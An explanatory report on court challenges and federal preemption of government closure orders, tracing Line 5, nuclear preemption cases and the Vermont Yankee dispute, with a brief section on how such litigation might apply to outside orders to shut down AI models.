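# Court challenges and federal preemption against government orders to close dangerous facilities

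## How a closure order is made and how it reaches a court

A closure order is a binding government instruction to stop operating a facility or system. In the United States, a legislature, a governor, an agency or a court can issue one, usually because it considers the facility too dangerous to run. The owner can usually ask a court to decide whether the government had the power to close the facility and used that power properly. The facility often keeps running until the court rules, which can take years.

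Three legal terms recur in these disputes. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction applies until the court decides the case, and a permanent one applies afterward. A court grants a stay to suspend an order or judgment while someone challenges it. In judicial review, a court examines whether a government body acted within its powers, followed a fair procedure and had adequate evidence.

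### Three kinds of order

A closure order can come from a state, a federal agency, or a court acting at the request of a government or private party. Line 5, a pipeline owned by the Canadian energy company Enbridge, has faced all three kinds of order. It carries up to 540,000 barrels of oil and natural gas liquids a day over 645 miles, from Wisconsin through Michigan to Ontario.

In November 2020, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, and the head of its natural resources department, Daniel Eichinger, ordered Enbridge to stop using the four miles of pipe on the lakebed of the Straits of Mackinac, between Lake Michigan and Lake Huron, within 180 days. Closing those four miles would in effect close the whole line. According to the *Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, the officials said that a tugboat's anchor had dented the pipe in 2018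 and that they feared a catastrophic spill. They relied partly on the state's rights as landowner, revoking the 1953 easement (a right to use another's land) under which the pipe crosses state property. The notice did not close the pipe by itself. Michigan sued in state court the same month to enforce it, and Enbridge sued in federal court to block it.

Federal agencies have closure powers of their own. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, can shut an interstate pipeline that poses an imminent hazard, or impose narrower restrictions. On August 25, 2026, a flatbed truck rolled into an open construction trench in northern Wisconsin and hit Line 5, releasing more than a million gallons of natural gas liquids. Ten days later, PHMSA ordered Enbridge to halt operation at the site and keep a half-mile exclusion zone around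 it, according to *Line 5 Permits Face New Tests in Two States* (Jones, 2026). By September 14, Enbridge had restarted the line through a temporary bypass, according to *Line 5 restarts in Wisconsin with bypass around leak site* (The Daily News, 2026). Wisconsin's natural resources department had asked the company by letter the week before the restart to stop building the bypass because it lacked state approvals.

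The court order grew out of a property dispute. Line 5 crosses 12 miles of the reservation of the Bad River Band of Lake Superior Chippewa, a tribe in northern Wisconsin. According to Scudder (2026), writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, Enbridge's rights-of-way across some parcels expired in 2013, the company left the pipe in place, and the tribe sued in 2019. In June 2023 the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued an injunction requiring Enbridge to stop operating on those parcels by June 16, 2026. Enbridge also had to clean up the parcels, adopt a monitoring and shutdown plan, and hand over profits from the trespass.

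The tribe had argued that a riverbank protecting the pipe was eroding, but it won on other grounds. The Seventh Circuit upheld the finding of trespass and held that federal law preempted a separate nuisance claim, according to Reuters' *Enbridge pipeline trespassed on Wisconsin tribal land, must be moved* (2026). A trespass claim depends on who may occupy the land, while a nuisance claim depends on the harm or danger the pipe creates, such as the risk of a spill. A pipeline protected from a nuisance claim can therefore still face a trespass claim.

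How an operator can challenge a closure order also depends on who issued it. If a state issued it, the operator's best argument is often that federal law leaves the state no power to act. That argument doesn't work against a federal agency, whose order the operator must challenge through judicial review. If a court issued an injunction, the operator can appeal and ask for a stay in the meantime.

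### States, the federal government and preemption

American states have a general power to govern, called the police power, which includes protecting public health and safety. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution grants it, but one of these, the power to regulate commerce between states, covers most large industrial facilities. The state and federal governments may therefore both have an interest in whether a reactor or pipeline runs.

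When state and federal law conflict, the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and the resulting displacement of state law is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into express preemption, which Congress writes into a statute, and implied preemption, which courts infer. Implied preemption has two forms, field and conflict.

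Express preemption is the easiest kind to recognize. The Pipeline Safety Act, for example, forbids states to set or keep their own "safety standards for interstate pipeline facilities". In December 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan held that this provision preempted Whitmer's order because the order attempted to regulate the pipeline's safety.

Courts can find field preemption without such a clause, where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave states no room. A state rule in such a field is preempted even if it is consistent with the federal rules. Nuclear safety is the standard example, and a state may not close a reactor because it judges the radiation risk too high. But Congress let states regulate nuclear plants for purposes other than radiation safety, so courts sometimes ask why a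 state acted, an inquiry called the purpose test.

Conflict preemption applies when a state rule makes it impossible to comply with federal law or obstructs Congress's purpose. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a state provision that let police arrest people they believed to be deportable without a warrant, because Congress had given that job to federal officers in most circumstances. For a closure order, the clearest conflict would be a state ordering a power plant to shut down while a federal agency ordered it to run, because the operator could not obey both.

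These categories overlap, because a statute with an express preemption clause can still preempt other state rules by implication. Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which preserves some state powers. The Pipeline Safety Act, for instance, preserves liability for injuries and property damage. It also gives the federal regulator no authority over where a pipeline goes, which many courts have read as leaving routing to the states. A state that cannot close a pipeline as unsafe may therefore still have some control over its location.

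The Supreme Court has often said that courts should not read a federal statute to displace the states' historic police powers unless Congress clearly intended it. This presumption ought to help a state defend a closure order, since protecting people from a dangerous facility looks like a central use of those powers, but it is unreliable in practice. The Congressional Research Service found that the Supreme Court applies it inconsistently, and several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it in express preemption cases since a 2016 decision. The Supreme Court has also declined to apply it where the federal government has long had a significant presence, as in maritime commerce.

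### Suing a state official: the Ex parte Young action

A private operator that believes federal law preempts a state's closure order generally cannot sue the state in federal court without the state's consent, because states have sovereign immunity, reinforced by the Eleventh Amendment. The operator can instead sue the official who would enforce the order. Lawyers call such a suit an *Ex parte Young* action, after a 1908 Supreme Court decision.

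The Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Young* (2020) describes a dispute over Minnesota's caps on what railroads could charge, which carried fines of up to $10,000 and prison terms of up to five years for disobedience. Railroad shareholders asked a federal court to stop the state's attorney general, Edward Young, from enforcing the caps, and the court issued a preliminary injunction. The next day, Young went to a state court to enforce them anyway. The federal court held him in contempt, and he took his case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against him eight to one.

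Justice Rufus Peckham reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law acts without the state's authority, so a suit against him is not a suit against the state. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, replied that the shareholders had sued Young only because he was attorney general, and that their aim was "to tie the hands of the State". Harlan seems to have described the suit more accurately, and the Supreme Court itself has since referred to "the *Young* fiction".

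The fiction survives because it lets people challenge a law without first breaking it. Without it, as Justia's *Suits Against State Officials* explains, the railroads could have tested the law only by violating it and arguing in their defense that it was invalid, with devastating penalties if they were wrong. That risk was real, since the Supreme Court eventually upheld the Minnesota statute in 1913. The owner of a plant under a closure order is in much the same position. It can obey and lose the business, or defy the order and hope a court finds it invalid.

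The operator brings the action by filing a complaint in a federal district court against the governor or agency head responsible for the order. The operator alleges that the order violates federal law, usually because a federal statute preempts it, and asks for an injunction against enforcement. Under the US Supreme Court's *Virginia Office for Protection and Advocacy v. Stewart* (2011), the threshold test is only whether the complaint alleges a continuing violation of federal law and seeks relief directed at the future. In April 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held that Enbridge's suit against Whitmer and Eichinger met this test.

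There are limits, several of which matter to an operator:

- The violation must be one of federal law. Since 1984 a federal court has had no power under *Young* to order state officials to follow their own state's law, so a complaint that a governor exceeded the powers of the office under state law belongs in state court.
- The court cannot order payment from the state treasury for past harm. An operator that shuts down for a year and then wins can reopen, but it cannot recover the lost year's revenue through this action.
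- Congress can close the route by putting a detailed remedy of its own in the statute, as the Supreme Court found in 1996 that it had done in a law on tribal gaming.
- A suit that would in effect strip a state of its title to submerged land is barred. The Supreme Court reached that result, five to four, in a 1997 case about a lake in Idaho. Line 5 lies on Michigan's lakebed, and the Sixth Circuit let Enbridge's case go ahead all the same.

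### Challenging a federal agency's order

An operator can contest a federal closure order by suing the United States directly, without naming an official as a stand-in for the government. Congress consented to such suits in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most federal agencies, as long as they seek something other than money. A court can set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates the Constitution or skips a required procedure.

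The route to court depends on the agency. Often the operator must first object within the agency and ask for a hearing. It then files a petition for review, in many cases directly with a federal court of appeals and under a short deadline. Orders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, must be challenged within 60 days. The judges normally hear no new witnesses and decide only whether the record the agency compiled supports its decision. An operator can therefore lose despite reasonable evidence that its plant is safe, if the agency also had reasonable evidence that the plant was unsafe. Filing the petition does not usually suspend the order, so an operator that wants to keep running must also ask for a stay.

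Some reviewing courts defer less to agencies. On July 31, 2026, as Jones reports, the Michigan Supreme Court threw out a state permit for a tunnel that would house a replacement for the Straits section of Line 5. It held that judges must decide questions under Michigan's environmental protection statute themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The decision went against the operator and shows that a facility's opponents, as well as its owner, can seek judicial review.

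### What a challenge can produce

A challenge that does not simply fail can end in one of three ways: a court suspends the closure order, a court strikes it down, or the order stands but takes effect too late to matter.

On February 27, 2026, less than four months before the shutdown date he had set in the Bad River case, Judge William Conley suspended his order and allowed Enbridge to keep operating the pipeline until the appeal was decided. Bloomberg Law's *Enbridge Pipeline Given Green Light to Operate Pending Appeal* (2026) quotes his concern about the "potential devastating impact" of a sudden shutdown on energy prices and local economies; he also cited relations with Canada. Courts weigh such harms, along with the strength of the legal challenge, whenever an operator asks for temporary relief. A suspended order is still valid, but during the suspension the operator continues to earn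 revenue while people nearby remain at risk.

A closure order that a court strikes down has no effect unless a higher court revives it. Vermont's attempt to close the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant failed in 2013, when a federal appeals court agreed that federal law preempted two state statutes and upheld a permanent injunction against enforcing key parts of them, according to Justia's *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013). The district court struck down Michigan's order in December 2025. Neither ruling was a finding that the facility was safe. The Michigan judge called protecting the Straits a critical interest and ruled only that the state could not protect them by closing an interstate pipeline.

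In the remaining outcome, the operator loses but keeps operating for a time. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that Enbridge must take its pipe off the tribe's land, but that the three-year timetable had been too aggressive. It told the district judge to give the company a reasonable opportunity to finish a 41-mile reroute around the reservation. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), the court reasoned that halting the line "without an alternative in place" risked breaching a 1977 pipeline treaty with Canada and hurting energy consumers. So oil keeps crossing the reservation, 13 years after the rights-of-way expired, until the replacement is ready. The tribe and environmental groups are also contesting permits for the reroute, and any delay they win may lengthen the wait. The existing pipe could still spill if the riverbank gives way before the reroute is finished.

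### The question for AI

A developer can switch off its own AI model whenever it likes, but it is much less clear what would happen in court if an outside body ordered it to do so. A state's order would raise the question of preemption, and a federal agency's order would raise the question of judicial review. In either case, a judge would have to decide whether the model could run in the meantime. Delay may matter more for AI models than for pipelines. Enbridge's Line 5 dates from 1953 and is still in use, whereas developers tend to replace their models within a year or two, so litigation as long as Enbridge's could easily outlast the model that the order was meant to stop.

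## Nuclear safety and the test of why a state acted

A state that is not allowed to close a reactor for fear of radiation may still be able to close it because its electricity costs too much. When either reason could explain an order, a court has to decide which one the state acted on.

### What the Atomic Energy Act leaves to the states

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under federal licenses, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. The Act has no express preemption clause, so courts have inferred from the rest of the statute which matters only the federal government may regulate. Much of that inference rests on a 1959 amendment, now 42 U.S.C. 2021, which let the federal regulator hand some of its work to willing states but required it to keep regulating four activities. Kenneth Karas's federal district court ruling in *Holtec International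 et al v. The State Of New York* (2025) calls these the core activities. They are the construction and operation of reactors and similar plants, the import and export of nuclear materials, the disposal of nuclear waste at sea, and any other disposal that the NRC considers hazardous enough to require a license.

Two savings clauses limit federal preemption. Section 2018 preserves the authority of state and local agencies over the generation, sale and transmission of electricity from licensed nuclear plants. Section 2021(k) preserves their authority to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". States therefore still decide whether they need another power plant, what its owner may charge customers and how to use the land. The purpose test also comes from section 2021(k). Because the section defines what states may do by purpose instead of subject, the same rule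 can be lawful or unlawful depending on why a state adopted it.

### California's moratorium

The Supreme Court first faced this problem in a dispute over nuclear waste, *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). The opinion describes two restrictions on new reactors that California added to its power plant law in 1976. Before anyone could build a plant, a state commission had to find that there would be "adequate capacity" for interim storage of its spent fuel. The state also stopped certifying new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a technology for disposing of spent fuel permanently. Utilities sued, and two federal district courts struck down parts of the law. In *Pacific Legal Foundation* (1981), an opinion by Judge Fletcher, the Ninth Circuit upheld the moratorium, and the utilities went to the Supreme Court.

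The justices found the challenge to the interim storage rule premature and ruled only on the moratorium. California could have had two reasons for the moratorium. One was safety, since spent fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years and there was no approved place to put it. The other was cost, since spent fuel builds up at the reactor without a disposal site, and the plant may have to shut down if its storage pool fills. A utility that builds such a plant takes on an unpredictable expense that its customers may have to pay.

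The Court held that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", except for limited powers that Congress had expressly given the states. A moratorium based on safety would have fallen within that field. But the Court accepted that California had acted for economic reasons, which put its moratorium outside the field. The Court relied partly on a state legislative committee's report that described the waste problem as largely economic.

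The utilities argued that the economic reason was a pretext. They pointed to the ballot initiative that led to the law, and to companion provisions that looked more like safety rules. As Karas recounts, the Court answered that voters had rejected the initiative and that the other provisions were not before it. It also declined to search for California's true motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. The search would also have been pointless, since a state that wanted no new reactors could refuse them one at a time on economic grounds.

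The Court also rejected the utilities' conflict preemption argument that the moratorium obstructed Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. It said that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power regardless of the consequences and had left states to decide whether it made economic sense. An NRC license allows a company to build a plant but does not require it to.

The decision was unanimous, which surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983). It has left states free to keep new reactors out for decades. New Jersey lifted its 50-year de facto moratorium in April 2026, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026).

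Closing a running reactor is harder for a state to defend than refusing a new one. The Court stressed that California had not tried to regulate how nuclear plants were built or run, and said such regulation would conflict with the NRC's authority even if the state's reasons had nothing to do with safety. An operator facing a closure order would quote that passage. The state could reply that it was not regulating how the plant ran and had only decided that it did not need the power.

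### Damages, employment claims and effects on safety decisions

A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not require state courts to turn away people hurt by radiation. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, had been contaminated with plutonium, and after her death a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. The operator argued, reasonably, that punitive damages exist to punish and deter, so an award for careless handling of plutonium regulates nuclear safety much as a fine does.

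The Court voted five to four to allow the award under state law anyway, because Congress had assumed that people injured in nuclear incidents could use ordinary state remedies. The majority acknowledged a "tension" between exclusive federal control of safety and damages under state law, but concluded that Congress had been willing to accept it. Damages under state law can therefore make an unsafe plant expensive to run, even though the state cannot order the plant to be safer.

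*English v. General Electric* (1990) concerned Vera English, a laboratory technician who lost her job at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina after reporting contamination. She sued under state law for emotional distress. General Electric argued that her claim fell within the federal field because it arose from complaints about nuclear safety. A unanimous Court disagreed. It held that a state law falls within the field only if it has "some direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders and operators make about radiological safety levels. The threat of lawsuits like hers might have some influence on how companies handle radiation, but the Court found that influence too remote to meet this test.

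English won, and the ruling narrowed the federal field for claims like hers. But the Court also said that the field is defined partly by a law's purpose and partly by its actual effect. Karas describes several cases in which operators have since used the effect test against state laws whose purposes had little to do with radiation. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit threw out a glider pilot's claim that a nuclear plant's negligent report to the police had led to his arrest, because liability would affect decisions about guarding the plant. In 2016 a Minnesota court blocked a disability discrimination claim by a worker whose employer believed he had a drinking problem, because federal rules required the plant's operator to vouch for anyone with free access to protected areas.

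In one such case, the Ninth Circuit in 2008 struck down a Washington State law on radioactive and hazardous waste at a site run by the US Department of Energy. The case resembles a challenge to a closure order because the court counted the consequences of closing the site for an extended period among the law's direct and substantial effects.

### The Virginia uranium case

The Supreme Court considered motive again in a case about uranium mining in Virginia, which has the largest uranium deposit in the United States. According to SCOTUSblog, the state placed a moratorium on uranium mining on private land in 1983. Once uranium ore is mined, it has to be milled into a concentrate, and the radioactive leftovers, called tailings, have to be stored. The NRC regulates the radiation from these later stages. A company that wanted to mine the deposit argued that Virginia's real concern was this radiation,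 which the state could not regulate, and that it had banned mining, which it could regulate, to prevent milling and tailings storage.

In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled against the company by six votes to three, but no opinion had the support of five justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the lead opinion, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh joined. He began with the text of the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the NRC power over uranium only after its "removal from its place of deposit in nature", so mining on private land is outside the federal field. If only the federal government could regulate the radiation hazards of mining, as the company argued, nobody could regulate them on private land, because the Act gives the federal government no such power there.

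That reasoning was enough to decide the case, but Gorsuch also criticized the purpose test more generally. He argued that field preemption has usually depended on "what the State did, not why it did it". Legislators may support the same bill for many different reasons, and he warned that judges who look for hidden motives risk "piling inference upon inference", as quoted in The Regulatory Review, and may displace the compromise that legislators enacted. He also thought that striking down laws because of what legislators had said about them would discourage open debate and encourage secrecy.

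Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that Virginia could ban mining for any reason, since the Act does not regulate mining. But she wrote that Gorsuch's discussion of motive "sweeps well beyond the confines of this case". She thought the Court had been right to ask why California acted, because the state's law dealt with building nuclear plants, which the federal government closely regulates. Gorsuch answered in a footnote that considerations about intent were "essential" to resolving the case, according to Roll Call's *Virginia wins uranium mining ban battle in Supreme Court* (2019).

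Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, dissented. Roberts accepted that states may regulate the safety of mining itself, but he thought the Act prohibited a state from banning mining as an indirect way to control milling and tailings. The company alleged that Virginia had done this, so Roberts thought the state's motive mattered even though mining was outside the preempted field.

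In his opinion, Gorsuch distinguished laws that come close to "core federal powers", such as California's, from laws far removed from them, such as Virginia's, and accepted that courts might examine a state's purpose in the first group. This is narrower than SCOTUSblog's reading, in which state purpose has no place in preemption. Running a reactor is a core activity, so an order to close one belongs in the first group and the purpose test still applies to it. How hard a judge should look for a hidden purpose is less certain. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) thought the split could lead to further disagreement over the motives of executive officials as well as legislators, which would matter when a governor orders a closure.

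### New York's ban on discharges from Indian Point

The most recent test of these rules concerns Indian Point, a nuclear plant on the Hudson River north of New York City that shut its last reactor in 2021 under a settlement. Its owner, Holtec International, is dismantling it. The site holds more than a million gallons of water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is impractical to remove. Holtec planned to treat the water and release it into the Hudson, as the plant had done throughout its operation. The estimated radiation exposure from such discharges is about a thousandth of the safety limit.

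In February 2023 State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill to ban radioactive discharges into any of New York's waters. His supporting memorandum said that more than 100,000 people drank from the Hudson and that exposure posed "a possible health risk" and a threat to property values. In May he introduced a new bill, and its memorandum did not mention health. It discussed jobs, real estate and development, and pointed out that a closed plant no longer brought the river towns any economic benefit to offset the harm. The version that became law in August 2023 bans radioactive discharges into the Hudson from the decommissioning of a nuclear plant, and all its legislative findings are economic.

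Holtec sued New York in April 2024. The state fought the case on the merits and asked the court to declare that the company had already broken the law. In September 2025 Karas ruled for Holtec, using a two-part test that a Minnesota federal court had assembled from the Supreme Court's decisions. Under the test, federal law preempts a state law that regulates a core activity if the state's purpose was nuclear safety. It also preempts any state law that directly and substantially affects an operator's decisions about radiological safety.

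Karas ruled for New York on the question of the state's purpose, which he described as "a close call". Holtec needed an NRC license to dispose of the water, so the ban regulated a core activity and Karas had to ask why the state had acted. Following the Second Circuit's 2013 decision against Vermont's statutes, he refused to take the economic findings at face value. But the sponsors had said repeatedly during debate that the bill was about the local economy. Holtec objected that the economic harm would come entirely from people's fear of radiation. The sponsors had more or less admitted this, and one told the Assembly that "public perception of a polluted, hazardous river" would hurt property values and businesses. Karas held that the purpose could still be economic despite the link to safety fears. He also declined to draw conclusions from the February bill, partly because the Supreme Court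 had refused to judge California's moratorium by an initiative that never passed.

The state also lost on the question of the law's effect. The ban ruled out a disposal method that federal rules allowed, so Holtec would have to choose another, such as keeping the water in vented tanks, letting it evaporate, or mixing it with clay and shipping it by truck or train. New York argued that all of these were safe and that Holtec had not shown otherwise. Karas replied that the test was whether the law affected the company's decisions about radiological safety, not whether the alternatives were safe, and that a law forcing Holtec to investigate and choose a new disposal method clearly did affect them.

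This is a broad reading of *English*. Almost any state rule about radioactive material at a nuclear plant changes what the operator does, so few such rules would survive, however sincere the state's economic reasons. It is also only a district court's reading, and the Second Circuit may not accept it. New York appealed in October 2025 (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). According to Averbach (2026), in *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*, the question on appeal is whether a state can ban a disposal that complies with the operator's NRC license. In late June 2026, the judges were due to hear argument "soon" (Engineering News-Record, *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*).

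The day after the ruling in Holtec's favor, a company spokesperson said Holtec was not looking to discharge the water in the near term, according to the Peekskill Herald's *Legislators, officials, residents react to talk of nuclear expansion at Indian Point*. The company has had less success in Massachusetts, where state officials blocked similar discharges from the closed Pilgrim plant. In September 2026, the plant's owner lost an appeal over releasing the water into Cape Cod Bay (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*).

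### One closure statute with two records

Much depends on the record. Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence statute barring anyone from operating a particular nuclear plant after December 31, 2030. The plant produces 8 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year.

In the first version, the legislature holds hearings on cost. State regulators testify that the plant's power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and that they could buy replacement power for $45, so closing the plant would save customers $120 million a year. A committee report recommends closure for that reason. In the second version, engineers testify that the reactor vessel has become brittle with age and that nearby towns could not evacuate in time. The committee report recommends closure to protect the public from a meltdown. The legislature passes the same sentence in both versions.

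In both cases the owner sues, and the statute regulates a core activity because it stops a reactor from operating, so the court asks about the statute's purpose. The statute whose record shows a safety purpose fails at once, and the court forbids the state to enforce it. Even if the engineers are right about the reactor vessel, only the NRC can act on their evidence.

With the economic record, the statute passes the purpose test but could still be preempted because of its effect, which depends on what the statute requires and so is the same in both versions. A judge who read *English* as Karas did might find that a forced shutdown directly affects how the owner handles fuel and waste, while one who gave more weight to the California decision might find that the state had made an ordinary choice about where to get its power. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a state statute closing a working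 reactor, so neither side could be confident of winning.

Real legislative records usually show mixed motives. Some legislators will talk about cost and others about meltdowns, and many will care about both. Karas dealt with this by asking whether New York had "an impermissible primary purpose". Under that test, a state's law can survive a few stray remarks about safety, but a judge has to rank the motives of a whole legislature.

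### Whether the test rewards concealment

The purpose test gives legislators a reason to hide their safety concerns. A law to close a reactor fails in court if its supporters say openly that they fear the plant. Legislators who know the California decision talk about property values instead, and their law may survive. Safety is harder to keep out of the debate when a plant seems more dangerous, so the test may be hardest on the states with the most to worry about.

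New York's two memoranda suggest that the incentive is real, though they don't prove that anyone was insincere. Harckham told the Senate that federal law controlled health impacts and that the bill rested on section 2021(k) and the California decision. Karas thought the legislature was trying "to thread a needle" that it believed the Supreme Court had created, and he distinguished this from Vermont, which had disguised its safety concerns. The distinction is fair in principle, but it's hard for a judge to draw from a transcript, especially once legislators know that a court will read what they say.

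The reply is that without some inquiry into purpose, states could easily evade federal control of radiation safety. Nearly every radiation hazard also costs money, because it lowers property values, deters tourists or requires cleanup. If courts accepted any stated economic reason, a state could close a reactor over radiation by citing the effect on house prices. The Second Circuit made this point in the Vermont case, quoting an earlier warning that legislatures could "nullify nearly all unwanted federal legislation" by publishing a suitable committee report. The statute's text also supports the inquiry, since Congress wrote the word "purposes" into section 2021(k), and a court can hardly apply the clause without asking what a state's purposes were.

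But "empty" is too strong, because even if courts ignored motive entirely, *English* would still prevent states from setting their own radiation limits or telling operators how to run a reactor safely. States would gain only the power to refuse or close a plant because they considered it dangerous. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have given them at least the power to refuse one. In a separate opinion in the California case, he argued that the federal field covers how to build and run a nuclear plant safely, and that a state may decide for any reason, including safety, not to have one. States would then have no incentive to conceal a safety motive, but the other seven justices did not adopt this view. It would also give states more power over nuclear energy when some critics thought they already had too much. *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy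 Resources Conservation and Development*, an article in the *Journal of Energy Law and Policy*, objected that even the economic ground let states interfere where the federal government had a substantial interest.

Courts could instead consider only a law's effect, which they can judge without determining why the state acted. But they would then have to uphold both versions of the hypothetical statute or strike down both. If they upheld both, a state could close a reactor out of fear of radiation, which the majority in the California case said it could not do. If they struck down both, a state could not close a reactor even to save electricity customers money, and section 2021(k) would protect much less state authority than its words suggest.

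## Vermont Yankee: how a state's attempt to close a reactor failed

Vermont passed statutes requiring its only nuclear plant to stop operating on March 21, 2012, unless the legislature voted to let it continue, which it never did. The state never directly ordered the owner to close the plant, but two federal courts applied the purpose test regardless of the statutes' form, and both ruled against Vermont.

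### The 2002 sale

Vermont Yankee, in the town of Vernon, opened in 1972 with a forty-year federal license. A joint venture of eight New England utilities originally owned it. Vermont used 55 percent of the plant's output, which supplied about a third of the state's electricity, and neighboring states bought the rest. In 2002 the joint venture sold the plant for $180 million to Entergy, a New Orleans company that owns reactors in several states.

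Entergy needed approval from the Vermont Public Service Board, a three-member, court-like agency that regulates utilities and issues the "certificate of public good" that a power plant needs under state law. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Decision and Order on the Merits of Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2012), the Board had raised the possibility of closing the plant early, and Entergy said it made large concessions for that reason. Entergy agreed to sell power to Vermont's utilities at favorable prices until 2012.

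Entergy also signed a memorandum with the Department of Public Service, the state agency that represents the public in energy matters. Entergy accepted that its certificate would expire on March 21, 2012, the same day as the federal license, and that the Board could refuse to renew it. It promised "to waive any claim" that federal law preempted the Board's power to refuse. The promise was of doubtful value, since a company may not be able to waive preemption. It was also narrow, because it covered only a decision by the Board, which had to hear evidence, make written findings and defend them on appeal to the Vermont Supreme Court. Within four years the legislature had taken over that decision from the Board.

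### Acts 74, 160 and 189

The legislature first became involved over the storage of spent fuel. In 2003 Entergy applied to raise the plant's output by 20 percent, which meant the plant would run out of room for spent fuel in 2008. A 1977 law barred new storage for nuclear waste without the legislature's approval. A later exemption covered the plant's former owner by name, and in April 2004 the state attorney general's office concluded that the exemption did not extend to Entergy.

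Entergy therefore had to lobby for a new law, and in June 2005 it got Act 74, which let the company build spent fuel storage with permission from the Board alone. As part of the arrangement, Entergy agreed to pay about $15.6 million into a state clean energy fund by 2012. But the Board could approve storage only for fuel from operations up to March 21, 2012. Storing any later fuel would take a vote of the legislature, and the reactor could not keep running without somewhere to put its spent fuel.

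Entergy and the Department signed another memorandum on the day Act 74 became law. It set technical conditions, such as how to space the storage casks and how often to check them for radiation, and included a new promise not to claim preemption. A Department official had told senators that anything involving radiological safety was better placed in an agreement than in the bill.

In late January 2006 Entergy asked the NRC to renew its license for another twenty years. Within about a week, a Senate committee was holding hearings on what became Act 160, which the governor signed that May. Under the act, the Board could no longer issue a new certificate unless the legislature first decided that running the plant would "promote the general welfare". A deputy commissioner of the Department warned a House committee that if the legislature did nothing, the effect would be a refusal, and suggested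 treating the plant as approved if a deadline passed. The final act included neither a deadline nor a provision for automatic approval.

Act 189, passed in 2008, ordered an audit of the plant to inform the legislature's decision. The bill's drafters first called the audit an "independent safety assessment", then renamed it a reliability assessment and removed most uses of the word "safety", with little change to the substance. In December, the consultants reported that Entergy ran the plant reliably. They had not examined the turbine or the generator, even though a failure in either would stop the plant from producing power. One of the state's own witnesses later agreed that those two machines affect reliability and not safety.

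### The leak and the Senate vote

On January 7, 2010, Entergy disclosed that test wells at the plant contained tritium, and by mid-February its investigators had traced a leak to an underground pipe tunnel. The NRC concluded in April that the leak had not harmed public health, and the state's consultants found that it did not affect the plant's overall reliability.

By then the Senate had voted. On February 24, senators voted 26 to 4 against advancing S.289, a bill to approve twenty more years of operation. Some of the debate was about money. Entergy had not offered Vermont's utilities a price they would accept for power after 2012, and Peter Shumlin, then a senator and later the governor whom Entergy sued, told colleagues that Vermonters would have to pay too much. He also cited the leak as evidence that the plant was unreliable. A study commissioned for the legislature and published the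 following month estimated that closing the plant would mean about 1,100 fewer jobs and more than $60 million less in personal income each year.

On March 21, 2011, after a five-year review, the NRC renewed the license until 2032. Entergy's state permission to run the plant had one year left.

### The suit and the refused preliminary injunction

Entergy sued Shumlin, the attorney general and the three members of the Board on April 18, 2011. Its main claim was that the Atomic Energy Act preempted all three acts. In its other two claims, Entergy challenged what it saw as a demand for cheap power in exchange for a new certificate. It argued that the Federal Power Act, which puts wholesale electricity prices under federal control, preempted the demand. It also argued that the demand violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have inferred from the Constitution that limits how far states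 can burden or discriminate against interstate trade.

The case went to Judge J. Garvan Murtha. Entergy asked him for a preliminary injunction because it had to decide that July whether to buy fuel. Replacing a third of the reactor core would cost $60 million to $65 million, and the shutdown for the work would cost another $35 million. Running the plant from then until mid-March would bring in about $90 million in revenue. If the plant had to close in March, Entergy would lose much of what it had spent on fuel meant to last years.

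On July 18, Murtha (2011) denied Entergy a preliminary injunction in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC et al v. Shumlin et al*. An operator seeking one has to show, among other things, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, and he did not think the fuel purchase qualified. If Entergy won the case, it would use the fuel and lose nothing. If it lost, valid statutes would have caused the wasted expense, and a court cannot remedy that kind of injury. Closing the plant early to avoid the expense would have been irreparable, but Entergy had not shown that it was likely to do so.

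Entergy also said employees were leaving faster, at a rate of 8.4 percent in 2010 compared with an average of 6.1 percent over the previous two years. It said buyers were reluctant to sign long contracts, and Murtha noted that a rating agency had turned negative on its parent company. He replied that an order lasting only until his final decision would not reassure the employees, the buyers or the agency. The trial was eight weeks away and the state could not enforce the statutes against the plant before March, so a preliminary injunction would have had nothing to stop. Instead of granting one, he had moved the trial forward.

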